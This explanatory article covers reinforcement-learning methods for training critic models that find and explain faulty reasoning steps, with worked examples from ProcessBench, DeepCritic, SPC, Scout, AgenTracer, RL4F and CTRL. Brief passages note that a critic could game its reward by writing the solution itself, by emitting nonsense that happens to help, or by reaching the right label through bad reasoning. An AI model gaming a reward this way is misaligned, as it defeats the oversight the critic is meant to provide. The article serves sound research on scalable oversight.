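# Training critic models with reinforcement learning to find and explain faulty reasoning steps

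## What is a critic model, and how is its work scored?

A critic model is a language model that reads another model's solution, judges whether it is sound, and explains any fault it finds. Since 2025 several research groups have trained such models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Most of this work concerns mathematics, because a mathematical solution splits naturally into steps and a computer can check the final answer.

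One problem asks for the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, reproduce an attempt by Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba. Shortened, and with steps counted from 0, it runs:

- Step 0: Cosine repeats every 360°.
- Step 1: 568 − 360 = 208, so cos 568° = cos 208°.
- Step 2: Cosine is symmetric about 180°, so cos θ = cos(180° − θ), and cos 208° = cos(−28°).
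- Step 3: Cosine is an even function, so cos(−28°) = cos 28°.

This route leads to n = 28, but the right answer is 152. A critic that reads the attempt should produce a verdict (the solution is incorrect), an error localization (the first faulty step is step 2) and an explanation. Here the explanation is that the identity in step 2 is missing a minus sign, because cos(180° − θ) equals −cos θ. For example, cos 150° is the negative of cos 30°. The model that wrote the solution is the generator. In some set-ups the generator also receives the critique and writes a revision.

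### Why train critics at all

People cannot check every long solution, and even good checkers struggle with hard ones. Zheng and colleagues hired annotators with doctoral-level mathematical training, but the annotators hesitated so much over competition problems that the team gave them the reference solutions. Even then, they disagreed about where the error was so often that the team discarded about 30% of the solutions.

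Training a language model to help with this goes back to *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, OpenAI, 2022). The team collected human-written critiques of short summaries and trained models to write similar ones. Labelers who could see eight model-written critiques found about 50% more flaws than labelers working alone. Because the assisted labelers might have accepted invalid critiques, the team also asked some labelers to write misleading summaries with a planted flaw. Assisted readers found the planted flaw 45% of the time, against 27% without help, and the writers of those summaries judged about the same share of critiques valid in both conditions (71% and 73%). The team acknowledges that the summaries were not very hard to check, so the experiment is a proof of concept for harder material.

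Later work also adopted this paper's distinction between two skills, discrimination and helpfulness. Discrimination is the ability to tell sound answers from flawed ones. Saunders and colleagues counted a critique as helpful if a human judged that it pointed out a real flaw. On summaries, the models were better at identifying poor answers than at describing the flaw, and larger models did not close that gap. On two synthetic tasks, addition and reading comprehension, the models were better at describing the flaw. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the distinction but defines helpfulness as how much the critique helps the generator correct a wrong solution, which a computer can measure without human judgment.

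### Imitation, then reinforcement

Saunders and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on example inputs paired with critiques, making each critique more probable token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). *REFINER* (Paul, Ismayilzada and colleagues, 2023) also used SFT, to train a separate critic for reasoning. Its training data came from correct equations that were corrupted by rule, for instance by swapping an operator, and then paired with a line of feedback naming the fault. With this small critic attached, GPT-3.5's accuracy on a set of arithmetic word problems rose from 67.1% to 70.6%.

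In SFT, people or a stronger model write example critiques, and the critic learns to imitate them. Saunders and colleagues listed this as a limitation of their own models, because a model trained by imitation is unlikely to produce a critique that no human labeler would have written. In reinforcement learning, the critic writes its own critiques, a rule scores them, and training shifts the critic toward those that scored well. In the critic papers, a round of SFT usually comes first, so that the critic already writes in the right format when the scoring starts.

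The usual algorithm is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Suppose the trainer gives the critic one problem with one solution and samples eight critiques of it. Three name the right step and earn 1. Five do not and earn 0. GRPO converts these rewards into advantages:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The mean is 3/8 = 0.375, and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625) ≈ 0.484. Each successful critique has an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484 ≈ +1.29, and each failure has (0 − 0.375)/0.484 ≈ −0.77. The update raises the probability of every token in the three successful critiques in proportion to 1.29, and lowers the probability of every token in the other five in proportion to 0.77. To keep the model from changing too abruptly, a clip limits how much a single update can gain from changing any one token's probability,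 and a penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model.

Some software divides by n − 1 instead of n when it computes the standard deviation, as *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) does in its derivation, which makes the advantages about +1.21 and −0.72. This difference is unimportant. It matters more that a critique's advantage depends on how many others in its group succeed. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) gives the advantage of a success as √((1 − p)/p), where p is the share of successes in the group. If only one critique in eight succeeds, its advantage is about +2.65. If seven succeed, each has an advantage of about +0.38, and the one failure has about −2.65.

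If all eight critiques of a solution get the same reward, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the critic learns nothing from that solution. More generally, Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that with 1-or-0 rewards, the strength of the whole update is proportional to the group's standard deviation. It is greatest when the group splits four to four and zero when the group is unanimous. A critic that finds the error in a solution only 5% of the time will miss it in all eight critiques in about two groups out of three. On a large collection of maths problems with known solve rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of unanimous groups at 44% for groups of eight. Those models were solving problems, but the same arithmetic applies to critics, so a critic needs training solutions that it judges correctly some but not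 all of the time.

GRPO in this form also gives the entire critique a single score. If a critique identifies the right step through a bad argument, training makes the bad argument more probable too.

### First-error labels and the ProcessBench F1

Scoring localization requires solutions labeled with the location of the first error, if there is one. ProcessBench provides 3,400 of these. Twelve open models wrote the solutions to problems from four public test sets, which range from school arithmetic (GSM8K) through competition problems (MATH) to olympiad level (OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH). Each label is the number of the earliest faulty step, or −1 if every step is sound. A fault can be a miscalculation, an invalid deduction, a misused concept or a missing justification. Up to five annotators labeled each solution, and at least three had to agree.

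Zheng and colleagues ask only for the first error because it is unclear how to judge later steps. In the cosine example, the reasoning about cos(−28°) in step 3 is correct, but that quantity should never have come up, so annotators could reasonably disagree about whether to mark the step as an error.

The labels also show that a solution can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Among solutions with a correct final answer, the annotators found a faulty step in 3.5% of those for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. "Correct" can therefore mean either that the final answer is right or that every step is sound, and on hard problems a verdict can easily be right in one sense and wrong in the other.

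The ProcessBench F1 is the harmonic mean of two rates, 2ab/(a + b), where a is the share of faulty solutions in which the critic names exactly the right step and b is the share of sound solutions it accepts. A critic that names the right step in 50% of faulty solutions and accepts 90% of sound ones has an F1 of 2 × 50 × 90 / 140 = 64.3, compared with an ordinary average of 70. A critic that accepts everything scores 0% on faulty solutions and 100% on sound ones, so its F1 is 0, while its ordinary average is 50.

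Real models come close to both extremes. These are results from Zheng and colleagues on the GSM8K problems, for general models that the team simply prompted to act as critics:

| Model | Right step named (faulty solutions) | Accepted (sound solutions) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 7.7% | 100.0% | 14.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 44.4% | 6.2% | 10.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 81.6% | 95.3% | 88.0 |
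| o1-mini | 88.9% | 97.9% | 93.2 |

The Qwen coder model marks nearly every solution as correct, while the Llama model marks errors in nearly all of them. Averaged over all four problem sets, o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from late 2024, scored 87.9 and GPT-4o scored 61.9. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model of the kind that later groups turned into critics, scored 32.6. These models are old now, but the measure is still in use. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports it for process reward models, which give each step a number without an explanation.

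A critic that correctly rejects a solution but names step 3 when the label is 2 gets no credit under F1. F1 also doesn't measure whether the critic's explanation is correct. *DeepCritic* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes a critique of a solution about four consecutive even numbers, starting at x, whose sum 4x + 12 is a perfect square y². The solution claims that y − 2 and y + 2 must both be divisible by 4. The critique rejects that step, which the paper marks as faulty, arguing that y only has to be even. But x is also even, which makes the claim true. For example, the smallest such sum is 36, so y is 6, and y − 2 and y + 2 are 4 and 8. The step may still deserve to be marked faulty for not explaining why the claim holds, but the critique's reason is wrong, and the F1 would be the same if the reason were right.

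### What happens after the critique

Helpfulness is measured differently, because it depends on what the generator does with the critique. The wrong-to-correct rate is the share of all solutions that revision repairs, and the correct-to-wrong rate is the share that it spoils. Yang and colleagues measured both on 500 competition problems with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the generator, revising only the solutions that the critic had rejected. Before revision, 370 of its answers (74.0%) were correct. With an untrained copy of the same model as critic, revision repaired 4 solutions (0.8%) and spoiled 13 (2.6%), so accuracy fell to 72.2%.

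Both rates here are shares of all 500 problems, so one can add and subtract them directly. As a share of the 130 solutions that were initially wrong, the 4 repairs are about 3%, so it helps to check which denominator a paper uses.

The more accurate the generator, the more it matters that the critic can tell right solutions from wrong ones. At 74% accuracy there are nearly three right solutions for each wrong one, so a critic that causes the generator to spoil 1% of the right ones must get it to fix nearly 3% of the wrong ones to break even. At 90% accuracy the break-even figure is 9%. A critic that gives excellent advice on wrong solutions can still do net harm if it raises too many false alarms, so Xi and colleagues report the accuracy of the verdict alongside the two revision rates.

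### Two ways to pay a critic

Any of these measurements can serve as the reward in GRPO or a similar algorithm, and critic training methods fall into two families depending on which they use. The first family rewards the critic's judgement. The critic receives a localization reward for identifying the first faulty step, as in DeepCritic, or a verdict reward when its verdict matches the known correctness of the whole solution. The second family rewards the effect of the critique, giving the critic a revision reward when the generator reads the critique and then produces a correct revision. CTRL, a method for training critics of computer code, works this way. Xi and colleagues call judgement rewards direct and revision rewards indirect.

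Judgement rewards are easy to compute because the trainer only compares the critic's output with a label. Labelling individual steps takes expert time, however. Labels based on final answers take almost no work to obtain, but they mark as correct the many olympiad solutions that reach the right number through faulty reasoning. A revision reward needs only a way to check the revised answer, not step labels. But it depends on the generator as well as the critic, because a strong generator may fix its mistake after a useless critique and a weak one may fail after a perfect critique.

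## How is a critic rewarded for naming the faulty step?

The simplest judgement reward compares the step number the critic names with the one on the label. DeepCritic, which Yang and colleagues released in May 2025, uses only this reward. They started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is a poor critic without training because it tends to restate each step of a solution and then approve it. They trained it first on example critiques and then with GRPO.

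### Writing the example critiques

The examples came from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a larger model in the same family. It critiqued solutions from PRM800K, a public OpenAI dataset in which people judged model-written maths solutions step by step. When a model critiques a whole solution in one pass, its comments on each step tend to be too brief to be useful. The team therefore showed the 72B model the whole solution but asked about one step at a time, stopping at the first step that the human label marks as faulty.

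Many of these first critiques followed the solution's own logic and repeated its calculation, which is a bad way to find a mistake. So the team asked for a second critique of each step, which had to either test the step by a different route or attack the first critique. The 72B model wrote 16 versions of this second critique, and the team picked one at random from those whose judgement agreed with the human label. If no version agreed for one or more steps, the team discarded the whole solution. Finally, the 72B model merged the two critiques of each step into one text, written as if a single reader had checked the step, had doubts and checked again.

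The second pass mattered most on the faulty steps. In the finished dataset, the first critique had misjudged 3% of the sound steps (738 of 23,706) and 14% of the faulty ones (565 of 4,100). The 72B model's real error rate must be higher, because these counts leave out the solutions on which it never agreed with the labels. The filter also checks only the judgement, so a second critique that correctly rejects a step but gives a bad reason still becomes a training example.

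Each critique stops at the first faulty step, so it can contain at most one. The dataset has 4,100 faulty steps in about 4,500 critiques, so roughly nine in ten of the example solutions must contain an error. However, about 85% of the judgements on individual steps are approvals.

### One point for the right number

After this round of SFT, the critic is trained with GRPO. It writes eight critiques of the same solution, each ending in a step number, or in −1 if it finds no error. A critique earns 1 if that number matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. Training includes no penalty for drifting from the reference model, so the critic is optimized only for this reward.

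The reward can miss errors in a critique's reasoning, as an example that Yang and colleagues print in full shows. The problem asks for the remainder when 2⁸ is divided by 5, which is 1. Step 3 of the solution claims that multiplying the remainders of 2ⁿ and 2ⁿ⁺¹ gives the remainder of 2ⁿ⁺². This rule is false, since for n = 0 it gives 1 × 2 = 2, whereas 2² leaves 4. The trained critic checks several products of powers, all of them true, but doesn't notice that they don't fit the rule, and it approves step 3, saying the pattern is correct. It then rejects step 4, where the solution applies the rule and gets the arithmetic wrong, and names step 4 as the faulty step. If the label is also step 4, the critique earns the full point despite having approved a false rule. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) uses the term "noised rewards" for cases like this,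 where a critique makes a mistake partway through but still reaches the correct judgement.

On average, the reward favours good arguments. A solution with six steps allows seven answers, one for each step and one for no error, so a blind guess is rewarded about one time in seven. Guessing succeeds more often if the labels cluster at particular positions, so the spread of labels matters as well as their accuracy. DeepCritic capped critiques at 8,192 tokens during reinforcement learning and kept only solutions with a certain range of step counts, so its critic probably had little practice on errors deep inside long solutions.

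### Human labels and Monte Carlo labels

Yang and colleagues ran the GRPO stage twice from the same SFT model, with labels from two sources. The first run used 40,700 examples from PRM800K. PRM800K's annotators could mark a step as neither wrong nor useful, and the team counted those steps as correct.

The second run used 14,200 examples with Monte Carlo labels, for which repeated trials replace the annotator. The team took problems from a public collection called NuminaMath-CoT and had Qwen models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters write several solutions to each. It dropped the problems on which every solution was right or every one was wrong. It then cut each wrong solution off after step 1, after step 2 and so on, and each time had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct finish it N times. Step k becomes the label if two conditions hold:

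- every continuation from step k, and from each step after it, ends in a wrong answer;
- from each step before k, more than half of the continuations end in the right answer.

If no step meets both conditions, the team throws the solution away. Here are three invented wrong solutions with N = 8, showing how many of the eight continuations succeed after each step:

| Solution | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Outcome |
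|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 0 | Label: step 4 |
| B | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Discarded |
| C | 7 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Discarded |

Solution B fails because some continuations succeed after step 2, but no more than four. In solution C, one continuation succeeds after step 4, so step 5 is the first step after which every continuation fails. Fewer than half succeed after step 3, and the same is true after step 4.

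Solutions with a correct final answer go through the same trials and get the label −1 only if more than half of the continuations from each intermediate step succeed.

Other labeling rules are less strict. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes the two usual ones. A soft label is the share of continuations that succeed, and a hard label counts a step as sound if at least one does. Under the hard rule, solution B would be a usable example with its first error at step 3. DeepCritic's rule discards that example to avoid steps whose correctness is in doubt.

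### What a Monte Carlo label measures

This procedure does not examine the step itself. According to *SCAN* (2025), a model trained on such labels estimates how likely the completing model is to reach the right answer from a given point, which differs from whether the step is correct because the completing model makes its own mistakes. The estimate can be low for a correct step or high for a faulty one.

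The cosine problem from the previous section shows one way the label can be wrong. Step 2 of that solution drops a minus sign, and step 3 correctly says that cos(−28°) equals cos 28°. Suppose the generator, continuing after step 2, rechecks the sign and reaches the correct answer, 152, in five trials out of eight, but never rechecks it when continuing after step 3. More than half of the trials succeed from each step through step 2, and none succeed from step 3 on, so the label is step 3, even though that step is valid. A critic that names step 2 and explains the missing sign then earns a reward of 0.

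The opposite failure, labeling a step before the actual error, happens on hard problems. Suppose a solution makes a correct but awkward substitution in step 3 and then an error in step 4. A 7B generator that cannot carry the substitution through fails all eight attempts to continue from step 3, so the success counts after steps 1 to 4 are 6, 5, 0 and 0, and the label is step 3. A stronger generator might succeed in six of eight attempts from step 3, which would move the label to step 4 for the same solution.

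Both of these examples satisfy DeepCritic's strict rule, so strictness doesn't remove the problem. It helps more with errors caused by chance. A generator that succeeds 20% of the time from some step will fail eight times in a row in about 17% of trials (0.8⁸), and a step with a true success rate of 60% will show more than four successes in eight attempts only about 59% of the time. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) notes more generally that repeating the same procedure can produce a different count, so a model that fits each ratio exactly may be learning noise. DeepCritic's conditions exclude many borderline cases, but they also discard usable solutions.

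The confusion between the two quantities goes beyond critics. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that some researchers use "process reward model" for a model of step correctness, and others for a model of the chance that a partial solution will succeed. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) defines correctness for the solution up to a given step, so once an error has occurred, every longer version is also incorrect. Success counts, however, can recover, as they do in solution C.

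### What the two kinds of label did to the critic

Yang and colleagues tested the critics on six sets of labeled solutions: the four parts of ProcessBench, the test portion of PRM800K, and MR-GSM8K, which covers school arithmetic. The last two columns below average the accuracies the team lists for each set.

| Critic | Average F1 | Right step named (faulty solutions) | Accepted (sound solutions) |
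|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, untrained | 34.1 | 21.9% | 83.9% |
| After SFT | 54.1 | 40.6% | 82.3% |
| After RL with Monte Carlo labels | 63.5 | 53.4% | 78.5% |
| After RL with human labels | 67.1 | 56.9% | 81.9% |

Nearly all of the gain is in finding errors. The untrained model named the right step in about a fifth of the faulty solutions, and the best critic did so in more than half. Acceptance of sound solutions hardly changed on average, but the change depended on difficulty. On the two arithmetic sets, the critic accepted more sound solutions after either reinforcement run than after SFT. On the harder MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH parts of ProcessBench, acceptance fell by about 4 points with human labels and by 8 to 11 points with Monte Carlo labels. The critic trained on Monte Carlo labels accepted only 64.3% of the sound Omni-MATH solutions, against 80.9% for the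 untrained model.

One would expect this pattern if the 7B generator's failures on hard problems had caused sound steps to be labeled faulty. It is not proof, because the Monte Carlo set is about a third the size of the human one, draws on different problems and may contain a different share of sound solutions.

The 3.6-point gap in F1 between the two runs has the same confounds. It isn't explained by the PRM800K test set favoring the run trained on PRM800K labels, because the gap is still 3.5 points without that test set. Imperfect labels can still improve a critic considerably, since the Monte Carlo run added 9.4 points to the SFT model. That run still relied indirectly on human labels, though, because the SFT model it started from was trained on critiques filtered using PRM800K labels.

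The head start DeepCritic gets from its example critiques may matter a lot. Monte Carlo labels have worked less well when models train on them alone. In the same table, Math-Shepherd, a process reward model trained on such labels, averages 32.6, while a similar model trained on PRM800K labels reaches about 59. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) found that a reward model trained on Monte Carlo labels gave almost the same scores to sound and faulty steps on ProcessBench. These models differ from DeepCritic in several ways, such as outputting a number instead of a critique, so it's hard to say how much of the difference comes from DeepCritic's example critiques and how much from its stricter rule.

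Better localization also led to better revisions. The untrained critic had lowered the 7B generator's accuracy, but the critic trained with human labels raised it from 74.0% to 77.2%, fixing 4.6% of all solutions and spoiling 1.4%. It also helped a 72B generator. A 7B model distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had a lower average F1 (63.4) but did better at revision, partly through answer leakage.

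### Errors planted by an opponent

If someone plants an error, its position is known from the start. *SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this in a game between two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One copy is the critic. Its opponent, which the paper calls the sneaky generator, takes a solution it did not write and changes a correct step into a wrong one.

Both copies need initial training. The opponent learns from pairs of correct and incorrect steps in PRM800K, with GPT-4 writing out how to get from one to the other. For the critic, the distilled DeepSeek-R1 model writes long critiques of PRM800K steps and GPT-4 shortens them. The critic then trains on the about 21,800 critiques whose judgement matches the human label.

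In each round of the game, an open model, the solver, writes a correct solution. The opponent picks one of five types of error and corrupts a randomly chosen step. The solver then finishes the problem several times from the original step and several times from the corrupted one. The corrupted step counts as a real error only if the solver succeeds at least 75% of the time from the original step and never from the corrupted one. If it counts, the critic reads the problem, the solution so far and the corrupted step, and judges whether the step is correct. If the critic catches the error, it gets +1 and the opponent gets −1. If it misses the error, it gets −1 and the opponent gets +1. The critic also judges some correct steps, gaining a point when it is right and losing one when it is wrong.

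The 75%-against-0% test is still a Monte Carlo test, but it has a control that DeepCritic's lacks. The solver's success from the original step shows that it can finish from that point, so a difficult problem is a much less likely explanation for its failure from the replacement. However, the test discards any corrupted step that the solver recovers from even once, so the critic would not train on errors such as a missing minus sign that the solver tends to catch.

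The penalty for harmless corruption was necessary. At the start, 21.5% of the opponent's rewritten steps damaged the solver's results. Training the opponent only to fool the critic lowered that share to 12.1%. When the reward required both fooling the critic and damaging the solver's results, the share rose to 33.6% over two rounds.

Chen and colleagues tested the critic on single steps, half of them sound and half faulty, so guessing scores 50%. On steps from ProcessBench, its score rose from 70.8% after SFT to 76.8% after one round and 77.7% after two. These figures aren't comparable with DeepCritic's F1, because here the critic doesn't have to search a solution for the first error. Its separate accuracies on sound and faulty steps changed less steadily than their average. On PRM800K, the first round raised the share of faulty steps caught from 74.2% to 86.1% but lowered the share of sound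 steps accepted from 67.8% to 59.4%. The second round restored the balance. On DeltaBench, which includes long solutions from reasoning models, the average rose from 54.9% to 60.5%, but the share of faulty steps caught fell from 64.0% to 52.8%.

The two players also need to be well matched. After the first round, the opponent won only 13.2% of its contests with the new critic, and a second round of training on those contests lowered the critic's ProcessBench score from 76.8% to 72.0%. Chen and colleagues suspect overfitting, and suggest that there is little left to learn from a lopsided game. They then matched the same opponent with the original critic, against which it won 32.5% of the time, and trained on data from both rounds, which gave the 77.7%. Similarly, training worked better (76.8% against 75.0%) when the critic made several attempts at each planted error and the team used errors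 on which some attempts succeeded and others failed, a mix that GRPO also requires.

SPC's game needs no manual step annotation and can keep producing new errors as long as the players stay evenly matched. But SPC first trains both players on PRM800K, a dataset of human-labeled steps, so the full method still depends on manual annotation, even though the abstract presents it as removing that need.

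### Late errors, long traces and near misses

Work from 2026 has kept the localization reward and changed which cases earn it or how large it is. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) trained a critic with 4 billion parameters that judges one step at a time. It sees its own earlier judgements and, unlike SPC's critic, all the later steps. In one diagnostic test, showing the later steps cut the share of cases in which the model misplaced the first error from 37.6% to 15.7%, largely because some steps that look odd make sense once the solution returns to them.

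GPRM's SFT examples contain planted errors, with a stronger model's analysis of each step. For GRPO, the team picked hard cases from PRM800K, which were solutions that were long, had a late error, or left the model with low confidence. Choosing late errors directly addresses the worry about label positions. GPRM's average F1 on ProcessBench rose from 72.3 after SFT to 74.3 after GRPO. DeepCritic's scores on the same four sets average 52.4 after SFT and 66.3 after GRPO with human labels. GPRM therefore finishes higher, but it gains only 2.0 points from reinforcement learning, compared with DeepCritic's 13.9.

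Finding the faulty step is harder in records of AI agents at work, because they can run to 200 steps. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, had people mark the first mistake in agents' attempts at programming, computer-use and science tasks. Six strong general models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, then tried to find it. The best located it in 26.8% of the programming runs and 32.3% of the computer-use runs. The team also trained a 4B critic called Scout, first with SFT and then with GRPO, and reports that it locates mistakes more accurately than the six general models.

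Scout labels every step, and an all-or-nothing reward for that task becomes too rare to learn from as solutions get longer. If a critic judges each step correctly 95% of the time, independently, it gets all six steps of a short maths solution right 74% of the time. That falls to 21% for 30 steps and 0.6% for 100. During training, Scout samples four critiques per run, so at 100 steps almost every group would receive four zeros, leaving no differences in reward for GRPO to use.

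The obvious repair is to give credit step by step, by averaging the share of sound steps that the critic accepts (Rc) and the share of faulty steps that it catches (Ri). That fails for the same reason as an ordinary average on ProcessBench: a critic that approves everything still collects 0.5, and since most steps in a run are sound, this is a hard strategy to beat. Rahman and colleagues multiply the two shares instead:

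reward = 0.7 × (Rc × Ri) + 0.3 × (1 if the overall verdict is right, otherwise 0)

In a failed run of 30 steps, 2 of them faulty, a critic that approves every step gets 0, because the product of Rc and Ri is 0 and the verdict is wrong. A critic that rejects every step also has a product of 0, but its verdict is correct, so it gets 0.3. A critic that catches one faulty step and raises one false alarm has Rc = 27/28 and Ri = 1/2, so it gets 0.7 × 0.48 + 0.3 ≈ 0.64. The verdict term helps early in training, when all four critiques in a group may miss every mistake and the product alone would give each of them 0. On runs with no mistake, the critic gets the step score only if it approves every step, which keeps rejecting everything from being a good strategy overall.

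Scout's reward gives partial credit for catching some of the faulty steps, but none for naming a step close to a faulty one. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does reward near misses. The system reads the log of a failed task attempted by several AI agents working together, and names the responsible agent and the decisive step. The part of its reward for the step follows a bell curve centred on the labeled step, so a guess one step off earns nearly full credit and a distant guess earns almost none.

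Whether partial credit for near misses is a good idea depends on the material. In a log of a hundred actions, a critic that lands one or two steps away still helps an engineer find the error. In the cosine solution, the step next to the error is true, so partial credit would reward the critic for rejecting a true statement. Partial credit also increases the reward for guessing. Suppose a log has ten steps, the error is equally likely to be in any of them, and the bell curve has an illustrative standard deviation of two steps. A critic that always answers "step 5" would receive an average reward of about 0.49, compared with 0.10 under exact matching.

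AgenTracer also has its own way of making labels. For a failed run, another model, given the right answer, goes through the log in order and proposes a small correction to one action at a time, and the system replays the rest of the task from there. The earliest correction that turns failure into success marks the decisive error. For a successful run, AgenTracer corrupts an action and keeps the result if the task then fails. Replay is a more precise test than DeepCritic's Monte Carlo trials because it checks whether fixing a given step is enough. But a helpful enough hint at a sound step could also rescue the run, and the label would then come too early. Even with about 2,000 such examples, the task remains difficult. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) tested several reward models on a benchmark of failed multi-agent runs and found it notably hard for all of them, including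 AgenTracer.

All these methods need to be given the position of the error. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to avoid this requirement. Its model, TIPS, writes out its reasoning, then labels every step and gives a verdict on the whole solution, but the reward depends only on the verdict. The step labels can therefore improve only if the reasoning that leads to correct verdicts also distinguishes sound steps from faulty ones.

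## How is a critic rewarded when its critique leads to a correct revision?

A revision reward depends only on an automatic check of the solution that the generator writes after reading the critique. This avoids both the expense of human step labels and the errors in Monte Carlo labels.

The generator stays fixed while the critic trains. The training algorithm needs the generator's text but not its weights, so the generator can be a commercial model accessed through a paid service. Training takes extra computation because every critique the critic tries requires a full revision and a check.

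### Two early versions

In *RL4F*, Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2023) trained a 770-million-parameter critic to help GPT-3, a model more than 200 times its size. They used SFT on example critiques, then reinforcement learning with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization). For summaries and everyday plans, the reward was the word overlap between GPT-3's revision and a reference text. For sorting words alphabetically, it was 1 − e/n, where e is the number of word edits needed to turn the revision into the correct list and n is the length of the longer list. If the correct list is "book, greek, house, mug" and the revision leaves out "mug", the reward is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75.

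Before any critique, GPT-3 sorted 63.7% of the lists correctly. Critiques from the SFT critic lowered that to 38.9%, probably because its training examples contained errors planted by rule, which differed from the errors GPT-3 makes. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy to 66.1%, mostly because the critic stopped making GPT-3's answers worse. A fixed message, "Improve the answer.", did almost as well at 65.9%, a difference of two lists on a test set of about 1,000. Critiques known to be accurate brought GPT-3 to 75.9%, so a better critic could have helped much more.

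This reward doesn't require the critique to be readable. If nonsense had made GPT-3 sort better, training would have favoured it. Akyürek and colleagues found little sign of this and guess that GPT-3 responds best to ordinary language, but they list the risk as a limitation.

*Retroformer* (Yao, Heinecke and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to agents, which are models that act in several steps, for instance by searching Wikipedia or moving objects in a simulated house. When an attempt fails, a 7B model writes a reflection on what went wrong, and the agent reads it before trying again. The reflection's score is the result of the new attempt minus the result of the failed one. *Retroformer* sets the agent's sampling temperature to zero to remove randomness from its choice of words, so that a change in the result comes mostly from the reflection. It then trains a reward model on these scores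 and uses that model to train the reflection model with PPO.

The gains depended heavily on the task. In the simulated house, with GPT-3 as the agent and one retry, the success rate was 97.8%, against 76.9% with Reflexion, a similar method in which an untrained model writes the reflections. With four retries on Wikipedia questions, it was 54% against 50%, and on a shopping website it was 36% against 35%. The last two tests had 100 tasks each, so the gains were four more correct answers and one more successful purchase.

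### What CTRL optimizes

*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, February 2025) introduces CTRL, a method for training a critic of computer code. Code suits rewarding a critic for successful revisions because unit tests, which run a program on set inputs and compare the outputs, can show whether a revision works. The critic starts as Qwen2.5-Coder, an open coding model with 32 billion parameters, and an unchanged copy serves as the generator.

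Each critique contains an analysis of the draft program, suggestions for improving it, and a verdict of correct or incorrect. The prompt forbids the critic from giving a direct solution. Without that instruction, the critic could earn the reward by writing the corrected program itself.

Let x be the problem, y′ the draft program and Q(c | x, y′) the probability that the critic writes critique c. Let s(c) be the chance that the generator, having read c, produces a program that passes every test. Training tries to maximize

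J = the average over problems and drafts of Σ Q(c | x, y′) × s(c),

where the sum runs over all possible critiques. Suppose that for one draft the critic writes either a specific critique, after which 30% of revisions pass, or a vague one, after which 10% pass. If it writes the specific critique 20% of the time, J is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.14. If training raises that share to 80%, J rises to 0.26. The only way to improve J is to write more of the critiques that this particular generator can use.

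CTRL gives the critic a reward of 1 if the revision passes and 0 if it fails. Unlike Retroformer, it doesn't subtract the draft's own result. Under GRPO the subtraction would make no difference, because all the critiques in a group are of the same draft, and subtracting the same number from every reward leaves the advantages unchanged.

### Example critiques written with the test results in view

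Before training, a critic rarely writes useful critiques. When the Qwen model critiqued its own programs at this stage, the share that passed on CodeContests, a set of difficult competition problems, rose only from 7.88% to 8.36%. Giving the generator the raw test output instead raised the share to 8.97%. When the model wrote its critique after seeing the test results, the share reached 11.76%. The model could explain a failure usefully once it knew how the program had failed.

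Xie and colleagues used this to make their SFT data. They ran each draft against its tests and turned the outcome into a hint:

- If the draft passed everything, the hint recommended brief, positive feedback.
- If it failed everything, the hint recommended asking for a fresh start.
- If it passed some tests, the hint gave a failing input, the expected output and the actual output.
- If it crashed, the hint gave the code and the error message.

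The model then wrote a critique with the hint in its prompt. It was told not to mention the hint, and the team discarded critiques that did. For SFT, they removed the hints and trained the critic to produce the same critiques from the problem and the draft alone. The critic therefore has to infer from the code what the tests had shown. People wrote the programming problems and their tests, but did not write or label any critiques.

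### Why the reward is noisy

The critic samples a critique, and then the generator samples a revision, so the reward depends on two random draws. The trainer observes only whether that revision passed, never s(c) itself.

In the example above, the specific critique succeeds 30% of the time and the vague one 10%. If the trainer tries each once, the specific critique earns more in 27% of comparisons (0.3 × 0.9), the vague one earns more in 7% (0.7 × 0.1), and the remaining 66% are ties. If the critic writes the two critiques equally often, the total variance of the reward is 0.16, of which 0.01 comes from the difference between the critiques and 0.15 from randomness in the generator's revisions. A localization reward doesn't have this randomness, because the same critique always gets the same score.

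Xie and colleagues describe the variance of the training gradient as proportional to the number of possible critiques times the number of possible revisions. This is better treated as a rule of thumb, since the example is already very noisy with only two critiques and two outcomes.

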